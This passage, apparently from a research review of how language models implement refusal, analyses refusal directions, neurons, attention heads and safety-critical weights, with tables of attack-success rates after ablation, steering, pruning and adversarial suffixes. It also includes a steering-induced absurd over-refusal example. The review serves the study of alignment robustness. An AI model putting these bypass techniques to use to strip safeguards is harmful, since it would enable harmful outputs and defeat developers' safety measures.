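They also added the harmful-request direction while the model was refusing questions about itself. The model usually still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was about 1 to 2. When they gave the model harmless questions and activated the features for harmful requests, it sometimes refused on absurd grounds, such as "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor."

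Khindkar and Povarova describe the opposite intervention as about ten times weaker. It raised the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens in refusals of harmful requests. The two increases are 7.8 and 2.5, a threefold difference, and the second is larger relative to its starting level. Each measurement used only ten prompts. The experiment shows that a direction can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision, but the difference in strength between the two interventions is less certain.

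Joad and colleagues saw the same effect across more categories. They steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person and asked it how to steal money from an old lady. It replied that an AI assistant cannot steal. With this steering, Gemma cited its nature or its limits in all 25 test refusals. The effect was weaker in Llama, where safety was still the most common reason given for refusing.

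### Refusal in written reasoning

In a reasoning model, refusal also depends on the chain of thought, because attention lets every later token draw on that text. *Beyond a Single Direction* measured this dependence on 100 harmful requests that a version of Llama 8B, trained by DeepSeek to reason, normally refused.

Steering against refusal changed fewer than half of the answers when the model kept its original reasoning, and nearly all of them when it could write new reasoning. With no reasoning, the share was in between, so the original reasoning must have been supporting the refusal. The new reasoning changed about half of the answers without any steering.

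The result comes from a single model, and the researchers didn't test which statements in the reasoning mattered. Searching for refusal phrases identified only 36% of the refusals in 50 hand-labelled answers, so studies that rely on this method could greatly overstate how often a reasoning model complies.

### How far a shared component explains the results

A component shared by all refusals, along with smaller components specific to each type, explains most of the findings on categories and wording. It explains why one direction can suppress many kinds of refusal, why some non-safety refusals persist, and why steering can change the stated reason while the model keeps refusing.

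The angles show that a single shared component is not enough, however. Suppose that each category's direction consists of a shared part of length a and a part of its own, perpendicular to everything else. The cosine between categories i and j would then be a_i × a_j. For any four categories, this gives

cos(1, 2) × cos(3, 4) = cos(1, 3) × cos(2, 4)

because both sides equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. Take hate speech, crime, unsupported requests and requests that are impossible to settle, in that order. Joad and colleagues' cosines for Gemma give 0.917 × 0.795 = 0.73 on the left and 0.499 × 0.573 = 0.29 on the right. Safety refusals must therefore have something further in common with one another, and so must refusals of requests that the model can't fulfil.

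Zhao and colleagues' two directions fit less neatly, because they correspond to successive steps in handling one request rather than different kinds of refusal. The cones fit least well, because Wollschläger and colleagues found several nearly independent directions that all affect refusals of harmful requests. The difference between safety and non-safety refusals can't explain these directions. Several inputs to one decision would explain them, but nobody has yet traced those inputs to where they combine.

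The difference-in-means direction is still a useful summary of how a model refuses plainly harmful requests. But a developer who protected only that direction would leave other ways to suppress those refusals, and would protect fewer of the refusals that are due to inability or missing information. In a reasoning model, the developer would also have to protect the written reasoning.

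## Refusal neurons

The refusal direction describes a model's activity but doesn't identify the parts that produce it. Attention and MLP blocks both contribute to activity along this direction, and a whole block isn't a small part of the model. Several groups have therefore searched inside the MLP blocks for refusal neurons, single hidden units whose activation affects whether the model refuses.

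### Why researchers look at neurons

The axes inside an MLP block aren't arbitrary, unlike those of the residual stream, because the block applies its activation function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0), and the function doesn't change it. Rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the result depends on the axes, training can favor lining up useful features with individual neurons.

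In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that makes the base version of Llama-3.1-8B prefer "The parents are" to "The parents is" when all other units are held at their average values. They needed about 100 times fewer units when the units were neuron activations than when they were entries of the MLP block's output, after the down-projection. With a better way of ranking the neurons, about 200 reproduced almost the entire preference. Choosing between two verb forms is a much simpler task than refusing, but the result gave researchers a reason to look for refusal among neurons too.

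### Neurons that change during safety training

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) compared neurons before and after safety training. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, and then to prefer harmless answers. The training learned only a multiplier for each MLP activation and left the original weights unchanged. Each neuron therefore kept its incoming and outgoing weights, so its activations could be compared before and after training.

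They gave each neuron a change score:

change score = √( average of (activation before − activation after)² )

The average covers every token of the answers the model wrote before safety training. Both versions process the same text, so differences in wording can't affect the score.

The researchers tested the highest-scoring neurons by copying those neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one at every token as it wrote its answer. They did this for 20,000 neurons in each model. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer answers lower scores.

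| Model | Share of neurons | Before safety training | With neurons patched | After safety training | Improvement restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report that the neurons recover over 90% of the safety performance, and they repeat the figure in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the version published at NeurIPS in 2025. For Gemma, the figure holds only as a ratio of the two final scores, and the share of the improvement recovered is 81%. On three other sets of harmful prompts, that share ranged from 67% to 104% across the models. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and patching the selected neurons raised perplexity by at most 0.1.

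This is good evidence that the neurons are sufficient, in the looser sense, to make an answer safer. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because nobody removed them from the safety-trained model. The training method also limits how far the result generalizes. It could only rescale MLP activations, so all its effects had to begin in MLP neurons. Ordinary safety training also changes the attention blocks and might rely less on neurons.

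The neurons don't seem to be reserved for safety either. Chen and colleagues checked which words the neurons' outgoing weights make more likely, and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but no words about danger. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. When the researchers copied the activations of these neurons from a Llama-2 model trained for helpfulness into the one trained for safety, the safety-trained model's answers became more helpful but less safe.

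Other searches found smaller sets. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of the model. This finding led to methods that train only those neurons.

### The 0.1% that differ most

Herring and colleagues use a simpler method that needs only one model. They run harmful and harmless prompts through it, record each neuron's activation at the last token, and subtract the averages:

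δ = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Arditi and colleagues used the same subtraction to find the refusal direction, but applied it to the residual stream. Herring and colleagues rank all the neurons by the absolute value of δ and take the top 0.1%. They leave out neurons that are among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts, since these respond to almost anything. They then hold the selected neurons at zero and count refusals on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

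They ran this test twice on eight aligned models. In the main test, they used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find the neurons. They used fewer prompts in the second test, which compared their method with steering along a direction.

| Aligned model | Refusals, main test | Refusals, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% → 34% | 43.4% → 20.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% → 47% | 57.6% → 26.3% |
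| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 34% | 88.9% → 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% → 18% | 72.7% → 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% → 12% | 97.0% → 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% → 58% | 92.9% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% → 2% | 82.8% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% → 8% | 65.7% → 5.1% |

In the main test, refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight models. Qwen2.5-7B almost stopped refusing, while Qwen2.5-3B still refused most of the prompts. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lost most of its refusals.

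The ablation did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions stayed within one point of the original, and the models rarely repeated themselves. But steering along a direction at full strength reduced MMLU accuracy almost to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered models had probably stopped giving readable answers.

This comparison overstates the advantage of targeting neurons. At moderate strength, steering reduced refusals by a similar amount with much less damage. Steering also differs from removing the refusal direction, which only slightly reduced general ability in the models Arditi and colleagues tested. Intervening on either neurons or directions can therefore suppress refusal with little loss of ability.

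### How far refusals really fell

The unmodified models refused at different rates in the two tests. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, refused 90% of the prompts in one and 43% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of prompts used to find the neurons in the second test, but that can't be the reason, because no neurons are ablated in an unmodified model.

Chance can't explain the difference between the tests either, since a refusal rate measured on about 100 prompts typically varies by only about five points. The second test seems to have left out one prompt, because its percentages are all multiples of 1/99. The tests may also have used different prompt formats, answer lengths or sampling settings.

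The choice of prompts affects how much ablation reduces refusals. Llama-3.1-8B started at almost the same refusal rate in both tests, but ablation left 34% of refusals in one and 5% in the other. Ablating the neurons selected with the smaller set of prompts removed more refusals in this model, while those selected with the larger set were more effective in Qwen2.5-7B. Which neurons rank in the top 0.1% therefore depends on the prompts used to select them.

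Both tests detect refusals by keywords, which is a more serious problem. Herring and colleagues also graded the answers on StrongREJECT's scale, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1. These grades rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models, although refusals in the main test had fallen by an average of 54 and 67 percentage points, respectively.

The paper doesn't specify whether the increases are in percentage points or relative to the original grades. If they are in points, and only the prompts that the models stopped refusing contributed, the average grade on those prompts can be estimated:

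Llama: 0.06 / 0.54 ≈ 0.11

Qwen: 0.31 / 0.67 ≈ 0.46

If the increases are relative, the absolute increases are probably smaller than the reported figures, since a model that refuses most harmful prompts starts with a low grade. Either way, most of the new answers from the Llama models seem to have contained little of the requested content. They may have been vague, evasive, or refusals without the usual phrases.

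Herring and colleagues describe the answers as coherent and useful, but their fluency measure and MMLU support "coherent" more than "useful". The ablation clearly reduced standard refusal language in both families. The evidence that it also made the models comply is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

### Whether the ranking finds the right neurons

Herring and colleagues don't report the control that Chen and colleagues ran, which was to intervene on the same number of random neurons. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, show why it matters. They zeroed rows of the weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often it refused requests involving hate. (They call a row a "neuron row", but it isn't always a neuron. A row of the down-projection, for example, collects the contributions of all the block's neurons to one entry of the residual stream.)

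The unmodified model refused 48.8% of these requests. Zeroing the rows with the highest average activation reduced the refusal rate to 12.4%, although that ranking doesn't compare harmful and harmless prompts. Zeroing a random 2% of rows, spread across the layers in the same way as a targeted set, reduced it to 27.4%. These ablations removed a much larger share of the model than the 0.1% of neurons in Herring and colleagues' experiment, so random damage would probably have had less effect there. Still, a fall in refusals alone doesn't show that an ablation removed something specific to refusal.

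Activation size is also a poor guide to a neuron's effect, because it ignores the outgoing weights. Suppose neuron A's activation is 4 higher on harmful prompts, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 along the refusal direction. Neuron B's activation is only 1 higher, but each unit adds 1. Neuron B contributes more to the refusal direction (1 versus 0.4), but a ranking by activation difference puts A first.

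A ranking can be very consistent and still wrong. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by average activation using 8 text samples and then 128, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994. But when they removed the 30% of rows ranked least important, the perplexity of the base Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 140,000. A method that estimates each row's effect on the output was slightly less consistent, but removing the 30% it ranked least important raised perplexity only to 98. Herring and colleagues rank by differences in activation rather than averages, which should exclude many neurons that are active all the time but doesn't correct for differences in the outgoing weights.

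*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studies models that accept images and uses stricter checks. It replaces a neuron's activation with its average on safe prompts rather than with zero, and it requires the effect on refusal to stand out from that of 300 control neurons. It then repeats the search to find any backup neurons that take over after the first ones are ablated.

The ranking may also explain why Herring and colleagues' neurons are mostly in the last layers. In the aligned Llama-3.2-1B, the final three of 16 layers contained 87% of the top 200 neurons for refusal, 86.5% of those for a task about capital cities and 82.5% of those for subject-verb agreement. If activations are generally larger in late layers, a ranking by raw differences will mostly select neurons from those layers, whatever the task. The paper therefore gives little evidence that refusal is more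 concentrated there than other behaviour.

Herring and colleagues also claim that the refusal direction "decomposes into" these neurons, but they didn't measure how much of the direction the neurons write. Even the whole blocks that Siu and colleagues selected accounted for only part of it.

### The same search in base models

Herring and colleagues also ran their search on the base version of each model. They found neurons with similar differences between harmful and harmless prompts, again mostly in late layers. In six of the eight models, ablating these neurons changed the refusal rate by at most about four percentage points. They conclude that base models can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and that alignment training turns this ability into a gate for refusal.

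The ablations are weak evidence for that, because most of the base models rarely refused even before ablation. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, refused only 2% of the prompts, so there were almost no refusals to remove. But refusals fell in the two largest base models, from 12% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 35% to 21% in Qwen2.5-72B. Both drops are larger than chance would usually produce, although the paper describes the base models as showing no meaningful change.

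Amplifying the neurons is a better test, since a model that rarely refuses could still refuse more often. Herring and colleagues doubled the activations and asked the models about picking a lock. The base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B changed what they wrote about locks but still didn't refuse. The aligned Llama model refused more firmly, while the aligned Qwen model repeated itself. This fits the idea of a gate that exists only after alignment, at least in Llama, but the paper shows only a few example outputs.

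Refusal neurons are concentrated in late layers in both the base and aligned models, but most of the individual neurons differ, so the paper's summary, "Fine-tuning transforms function, not structure", is true only of the layers. Among the top 200 refusal neurons, the base and aligned models shared 17 in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. That is more than chance, since two random sets with the same concentration in late layers would share about one. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to training, because the researchers used only eight prompts of each kind and didn't check how much the set would change if they repeated the search on the same model with other prompts.

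### How much refusal exists before alignment

Base models can refuse far more often than these results suggest. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models, which refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. How often a base model refuses depends heavily on how the prompt is laid out. In a later check, the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant.

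In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the base model seemed to refuse in the same way as the chat model. The chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, and removing it almost eliminated the base model's refusals. But the base version of LLaMA 1 7B refused bluntly or claimed not to understand, and removing the direction didn't stop this.

Meta trained LLaMA 1 mostly on text from before the release of ChatGPT. Newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations that ended up in their training data. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could also explain the difference, and three models are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

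Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for the parts of base models that produce these early refusals. (This is not the group that discovered super weights.) They kept the weights fixed and learned an on-off switch for each row of the MLP matrices. They trained the switches so that the selected rows would produce refusals with all other MLP rows off, and the remaining rows would produce harmful answers with the selected ones off. A penalty kept the selected set small.

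In Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the search selected 0.74 to 0.80% of the rows. The intact base models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful prompts that the search hadn't used. With the selected rows ablated, they refused none. On another set of prompts, ablating these rows raised the share of harmful answers from 33–48% to 88–91%, while ablating the same number of random rows had a much smaller effect.

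This qualifies Herring and colleagues' conclusion, since some base models do contain small sets of units that are necessary for their refusals. Yu and colleagues were more likely to find such units because they chose rows by the effect of switching them off, whereas Herring and colleagues chose neurons by how they respond to prompts.

It is also more likely to create a behaviour that the model didn't have in that form. With only the selected rows, the model refused 100% of harmful prompts, but the main results don't include harmless prompts, so it might refuse everything. Separate searches on the same model found sets of rows that overlapped by only 26% on average, which suggests that different sets can produce the same behaviour.

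Yu and colleagues then followed Llama-3-8B through safety training, starting each search from the previous set of rows. The selected rows changed gradually, with the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints falling from 98% to 78%. The base model's set overlapped by about 60% with those found after several steps of training. This method makes the sets look more alike than separate searches would, so the training could have changed more than these figures indicate.

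*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) supports the view that most of the refusal gate forms during alignment. The gate's cosine similarity to the early refusal direction in a base model was only 0.155, about twice the value in a matched control. The gate responded to a signal for harm, but hardly to the model's broader moral judgement.

These studies suggest that pretraining produces a signal for harm and, in many models, a weak tendency to refuse. Alignment training makes refusal much more reliable, and probably uses many neurons that weren't involved before. How much it builds from scratch seems to vary between models. Refusal rates alone can't show how much, because changing the prompt can alter a base model's rate as much as training does.

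### How few neurons are enough

The smallest set reported so far is a single neuron. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi et al., 2026) reports individual neurons that are each enough to suppress refusal, in seven aligned models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families.

A small experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B gave a contrary result. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a blog post about roughly 20 hours of exploratory work, ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the first word of the answer. Changing 100 to 200 neurons in the base model made it start answering some harmful questions instead of repeating them. In the aligned version, changing 2,000 neurons, or 0.8% of the total, did not stop a refusal.

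Changing the 2,000 neurons made refusal less likely but didn't stop it. Before the change, the word that began the refusal scored 14.4 higher than the alternative. Scores are on a log scale, so the odds were about 1.8 million to one in favour of refusal. The change narrowed the gap by 7.5, which still left odds of about 1,000 to one. Replacing the entire output of the late MLP blocks didn't stop the refusal either. Only replacing the residual stream at every layer and position did, and that is close to giving the model a different prompt.

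The blogger's conclusion that alignment spreads refusal across the whole network goes further than the evidence, which comes from one aligned model and very few prompts. The ranking could also have missed the neurons that matter, especially if they act at earlier tokens. Cheng and colleagues suppressed most refusals in Gemma 2 2B by subtracting a single vector, so refusal in this model depends on something compact, even if it isn't a small set of neurons.

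Attention may account for the difference. Siu and colleagues found that attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, and Gemma-2-2B was one of the models they tested. If attention contributes enough of the direction in Gemma, changing MLP neurons will leave much of the signal in place. In Qwen and Llama, the signal may pass through a few neurons before reaching the output. Testing this would require running the same search, with the same prompts and controls, on all three model families.

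## Weights that refusal depends on

Ablating a neuron removes about 12,000 weights, some of which may have nothing to do with refusal. In the invented network with units A, B and C, only deleting individual weights could remove refusal without affecting the labelling. Wei and colleagues looked for weights like these in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, two models that Meta released in 2023.

The researchers wanted to isolate the weights that serve only refusal, which is hard because refusing also takes ordinary skills. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to recognise that the user wants a list of steps and that fraud is illegal, and write a grammatical answer.

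### Estimating what a weight does

Wei and colleagues collected the model's refusals of harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard set of such prompts. They measured how strongly the model favoured each refusal by its loss:

L = −log p(refusal, given the instruction)

The loss rises as the refusal becomes less likely. Zeroing each weight in turn and recomputing the loss would take billions of runs, so they estimated the effect from the gradient ∂L/∂W, which is the slope of the loss as the weight W changes. Zeroing a weight changes it by −W. If the slope stayed constant all the way to zero, the loss would change by

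change in L ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W

The importance score is the size of this estimate, |W · ∂L/∂W|, averaged over 128 examples. It comes from SNIP, a 2019 method for shrinking networks by deleting unimportant weights. Here it is for three invented weights, along with the same score computed on ordinary tasks:

| Weight | Value | Slope of refusal loss | Estimated change in loss if zeroed | Refusal score | Ordinary-task score |
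|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.02 | +0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.3 | +0.030 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

C is the smallest weight but matters most for refusal, because the loss is so sensitive to it. Zeroing it would multiply the refusal's probability by about 0.97. B is the largest weight and matters least, and zeroing it would make the refusal slightly more likely. The score doesn't show whether zeroing a weight would make the refusal more or less likely, although a later version does.

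The score estimates the effect of removing one weight at a time, and it is based on the assumption that the effect is proportional to the change in the weight. But the researchers remove millions of weights together, and two weights can both look unimportant if each compensates when the other is removed. The score can therefore only suggest candidates, which researchers have to test by removing them.

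### Subtracting what ordinary tasks need

Wei and colleagues computed the same score on ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. They then took a set difference:

safety-critical weights = top weights for refusal − top weights for ordinary tasks

Suppose each list holds two of the three invented weights. The refusal list contains C and A, and the ordinary-task list contains C and B, so subtracting the second list from the first leaves only A. The subtraction removes C, the most important weight for refusal, because C is also important for ordinary tasks.

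The method ranks the weights within each row of each matrix and selects the same share from every row, so the candidates always span the whole network. It can find a small share of weights that refusal depends on, but it is poorly suited to showing that refusal sits in a few layers.

They did something similar for low-rank parts of each matrix. A matrix of rank R is a sum of R simple matrices, each of which writes along a single output direction, and Wei and colleagues call these components "ranks". For each matrix, they recorded the outputs while the model processed refusals and found the directions that carried most of that output. They repeated this with ordinary answers. If Π_s projects onto the main directions for refusals and Π_u onto those for ordinary answers, the part to remove is

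ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

Π_s keeps the part of W's output that lies along the refusal directions, and I − Π_u then removes the part of that along the ordinary directions. The result is ΔW, and the new matrix is W − ΔW.

For example, suppose a matrix has two outputs, refusals lie along (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary answers lie along (1, 0). The step changes a refusal output of (3, 4) to (3, 0), removing only the part perpendicular to ordinary answers. But it also changes an ordinary output of (5, 0) to (5, −2.4). The step leaves ordinary answers unchanged only if the two sets of directions are perpendicular.

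Removing a few ranks changes almost every entry of the matrix, as removing the refusal direction does, so a share of ranks cannot be compared with a share of weights.

### What the removals did

Wei and colleagues tested the models on another 100 AdvBench instructions in three ways. They gave the instructions on their own, added text optimised to weaken refusals (an adversarial suffix), or sampled five answers and counted a success if any was not a refusal. Accuracy is the average over their six tests of general ability, and guessing would average about 37.5%.

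| Model | Part removed | Attack success, plain | With suffix | With five samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| 7B | 6 of 4,096 ranks | 71% | 97% | 91% | 59% |
| 13B | 0.66% of weights | 30% | 82% | 83% | 60% |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 96% | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| 13B | 120 of 5,120 ranks | 41% | 97% | 91% | 61% |

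The intact 7B model refused all the plain requests and was 58% accurate. Removing 2.41% of its weights ended almost all of those refusals, and accuracy stayed above 50%. The paper puts the critical parts at about 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks, but these are roughly the upper limits in its main comparison, and removing less was often sufficient.

The fall from 58% to 51% is a third of the 7B model's accuracy above guessing, though the abstract describes the loss of general ability as mild. The result is probably also a little too favorable, because the researchers tried many list sizes and reported the best. Phrase matching may have counted some vague or garbled answers among the 92%.

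Removing ranks did less harm in the 7B model but left more refusals in place. In the 13B model, the removals that preserved accuracy raised plain attack success to only 30–41%. A more damaging removal raised it to 91% but lowered accuracy to 52%.

Removing under 1% of the weights was enough to overcome refusal only when the model was also under attack. This is clearer in the 13B model than in the 7B model, where attack suffixes had some success even before any weights were removed. The suffixes never worked on the intact 13B model, but they worked 82% of the time once 0.66% of its weights were removed. A model probably refuses plain requests by a wide margin, so removing a few weights narrows the margin but doesn't change the answer unless the model is also attacked.

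Wei and colleagues also removed the weights that scored lowest for refusal. The 7B model still refused nearly all plain harmful requests after losing up to 55% of its weights, which supports the score. Removing a random 10% of the weights lowered accuracy to below 50% and noticeably weakened refusals.

### How much refusal shares with other abilities

Without the subtraction, removing the top 1% of safety weights ended refusals in the 7B model but also cut accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing the one rank that mattered most for refusals from each matrix, also without the subtraction, left accuracy at 38%.

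Wei and colleagues conclude that the parts most important for safety may also be crucial for general ability. However, a super weight could explain much of the collapse in accuracy. Llama-2-7B-chat has one, and a score based on the loss would probably rank it highly for any kind of text. It would then appear on both lists, so the subtraction would leave it in place. The collapse therefore doesn't show how many weights safety and general ability share.

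The overlap between the two lists is better evidence. When the lists were the same size, 37% to 54% of the weights on the refusal list were also on the ordinary-task list, as calculated from the number left after subtraction. Two random lists of that size would share only a few percent of their weights.

To compare layers, Wei and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

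J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of 100 weights with 50 in common contain 150 different weights between them, so their index is 50/150, or 0.33. For ranks, they measured the overlap between the space spanned by the main output directions for refusals and the space spanned by those for ordinary answers. This overlap ranges from 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular to 1 if they coincide.

Both measures showed less overlap in MLP layers than in attention layers. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that MLP layers store more specialised knowledge. A plausible reason is that a model needs its attention layers for every request, while MLP neurons can respond to particular content.

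### Attention heads that predict harm

Researchers often locate a behaviour by probing, or training a simple classifier on the activity of one part of a model. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate, and the worst reached 78%.

When they removed the heads with the best classifiers, the model lost fewer refusals at the same accuracy than with the set difference. Like unit C in the invented network, a head can predict refusal without contributing to it. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different collections and differed in topic and wording, so any head that carried information about the text could help separate them. Because many heads scored near the top, small differences in classifier accuracy are weak evidence of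 which ones matter.

Despite the failure of probing, attention heads can be good targets if researchers choose them by their effects. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled heads one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed on harmful prompts. Most heads had almost no effect, but disabling the most influential one for each prompt raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-chat, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B, which other developers built from the same base model.

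The result depended heavily on how Zhou and colleagues disabled a head, though. When they chose heads for whole sets of prompts, one method raised attack success in Llama-2-7B-chat by 63 to 68 points on average. Another, which shrank the heads' output to almost nothing, raised it by at most 2 points. They suggest that redundancy hides the importance of some heads. But the more effective method may also have sent later layers an abnormal signal, which would then have caused part of the damage, rather than missing information causing all of it.

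They also replaced only the aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model, and the model kept most of its safety. Refusal may therefore use attention weights learned in pretraining, with the changes specific to refusal mostly in other weights. That would fit the lower overlap in MLP layers.

### Repeating the measurement

Wei and colleagues tested only one model family, because few other models with public weights had strong safety training at the time. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) tested Llama-2-7B-chat again with a different score. They multiplied the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, which doesn't require computing a gradient. They kept the set difference and used the same collection of harmful prompts.

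Their result was close to the original. Removing 2.95% of the weights raised attack success to 91% and lowered accuracy on a short set of benchmarks from 52.2% to 47.1%. Within the MLP blocks, the effect was concentrated in the down-projections. Down-projection weights made up only a tenth of the MLP weights in the set (0.19% of the model), but removing them alone gave 53% attack success, compared with 86% for removing all the MLP weights in the set. Karamat and Chamon did not test the removal of random weights for comparison, and they too relied on refusal phrases.

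The best evidence from newer models comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They ranked weights by the gradient-based score and by their own new score, then added random noise to the top-ranked weights instead of zeroing them. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, when 3% of the weights have noise added.

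| Aligned model | Intact | Random weights | Top by gradient-based score | Top by new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 17.5% | 48.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.5% | 20.4% | 35.2% | 51.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 22.0% | 53.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.8% | 17.2% | 32.4% |
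| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9.1% | 9.6% | 17.8% | 37.9% |

In every model, adding noise to the top-ranked weights raised attack success much more than adding it to random ones. But with the weights ranked by the gradient-based score, the increase was only 8 to 33 points, far less than removing weights caused in Llama-2-chat. This doesn't show that refusal is more spread out in newer models, because the experiments differ in other ways. Noise is milder than removal, and Qi and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest of five grades for compliance. They also didn't exclude the weights that ordinary tasks need, or report accuracy after adding the noise. Their results support the claim that refusal depends on a small share of the weights, but not that those weights serve refusal alone.

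Qi and colleagues criticise the older score on two grounds. Multiplying by W assumes that larger weights will change more, so they multiply by the standard deviation of the weights instead. And the older loss measures the probability of one particular refusal, so they use the gradient of a judge model's estimate that the answer is safe:

new score = |σ(W) · ∂S/∂W|

Here S is the average probability that the answer is safe. The new score did better in all seven models, but the test may favour it because the older score estimates the effect of zeroing a weight, and this comparison didn't involve zeroing any weights.

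The weights that rank highest on the new score are also in different places. In ordinary (dense) models, many are in the value matrices of the attention blocks in the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, most are in the experts of late layers. The two studies measured different things, so these results may not conflict with the earlier focus on MLP layers. Value matrices can matter a great deal for refusal and just as much for everything else, in which case a set difference would remove many of their weights from the list.

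### Do different prompts pick out the same weights?

If refusal depends on a fixed set of weights, searches using different harmful prompts should find the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* on the two Llama-2-chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the gradient-based search on ten sets of prompts, which gave ten lists of weights. The overlap, measured as the number of weights on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.28 to 0.46. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after they subtracted the weights for ordinary tasks, so much of the overlap was not specific to refusal.

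These figures can be low even when the lists share most of their weights, because an overlap across ten lists is a strict measure. Suppose that 69% of every list is a common core and the remaining 31% appears on no other list. The overlap is then 0.69 / (0.69 + 10 × 0.31) = 0.18, within the range that Li and colleagues found. The same overlap could also come from a much smaller core, if the remaining weights appear on several lists but not all ten.

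The choice of weights seems to depend partly on the subject of the prompts. When each set of prompts covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, sets with more similar prompts tended to produce more similar lists of weights, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The comparison covered only five kinds of harm, and some of the correlations could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues compared the lists but didn't remove the weights on them, so it is unclear whether each list's weights control refusal in general or mainly refusals on that list's subject. If they mainly control refusals on one subject, a developer who protected only the weights identified with one set of prompts would leave other refusals unprotected. Even protecting every weight on a complete list might not be enough, since Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could still undo refusals when they froze the safety-critical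 weights.

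## Weights that harmful answers depend on

A model's ability to write harmful answers may depend on different weights from its ability to refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that harmful answers depend on in the aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B) made the models much worse at producing harmful answers, even when an attack got past their refusals.

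### Why the sign of the score matters

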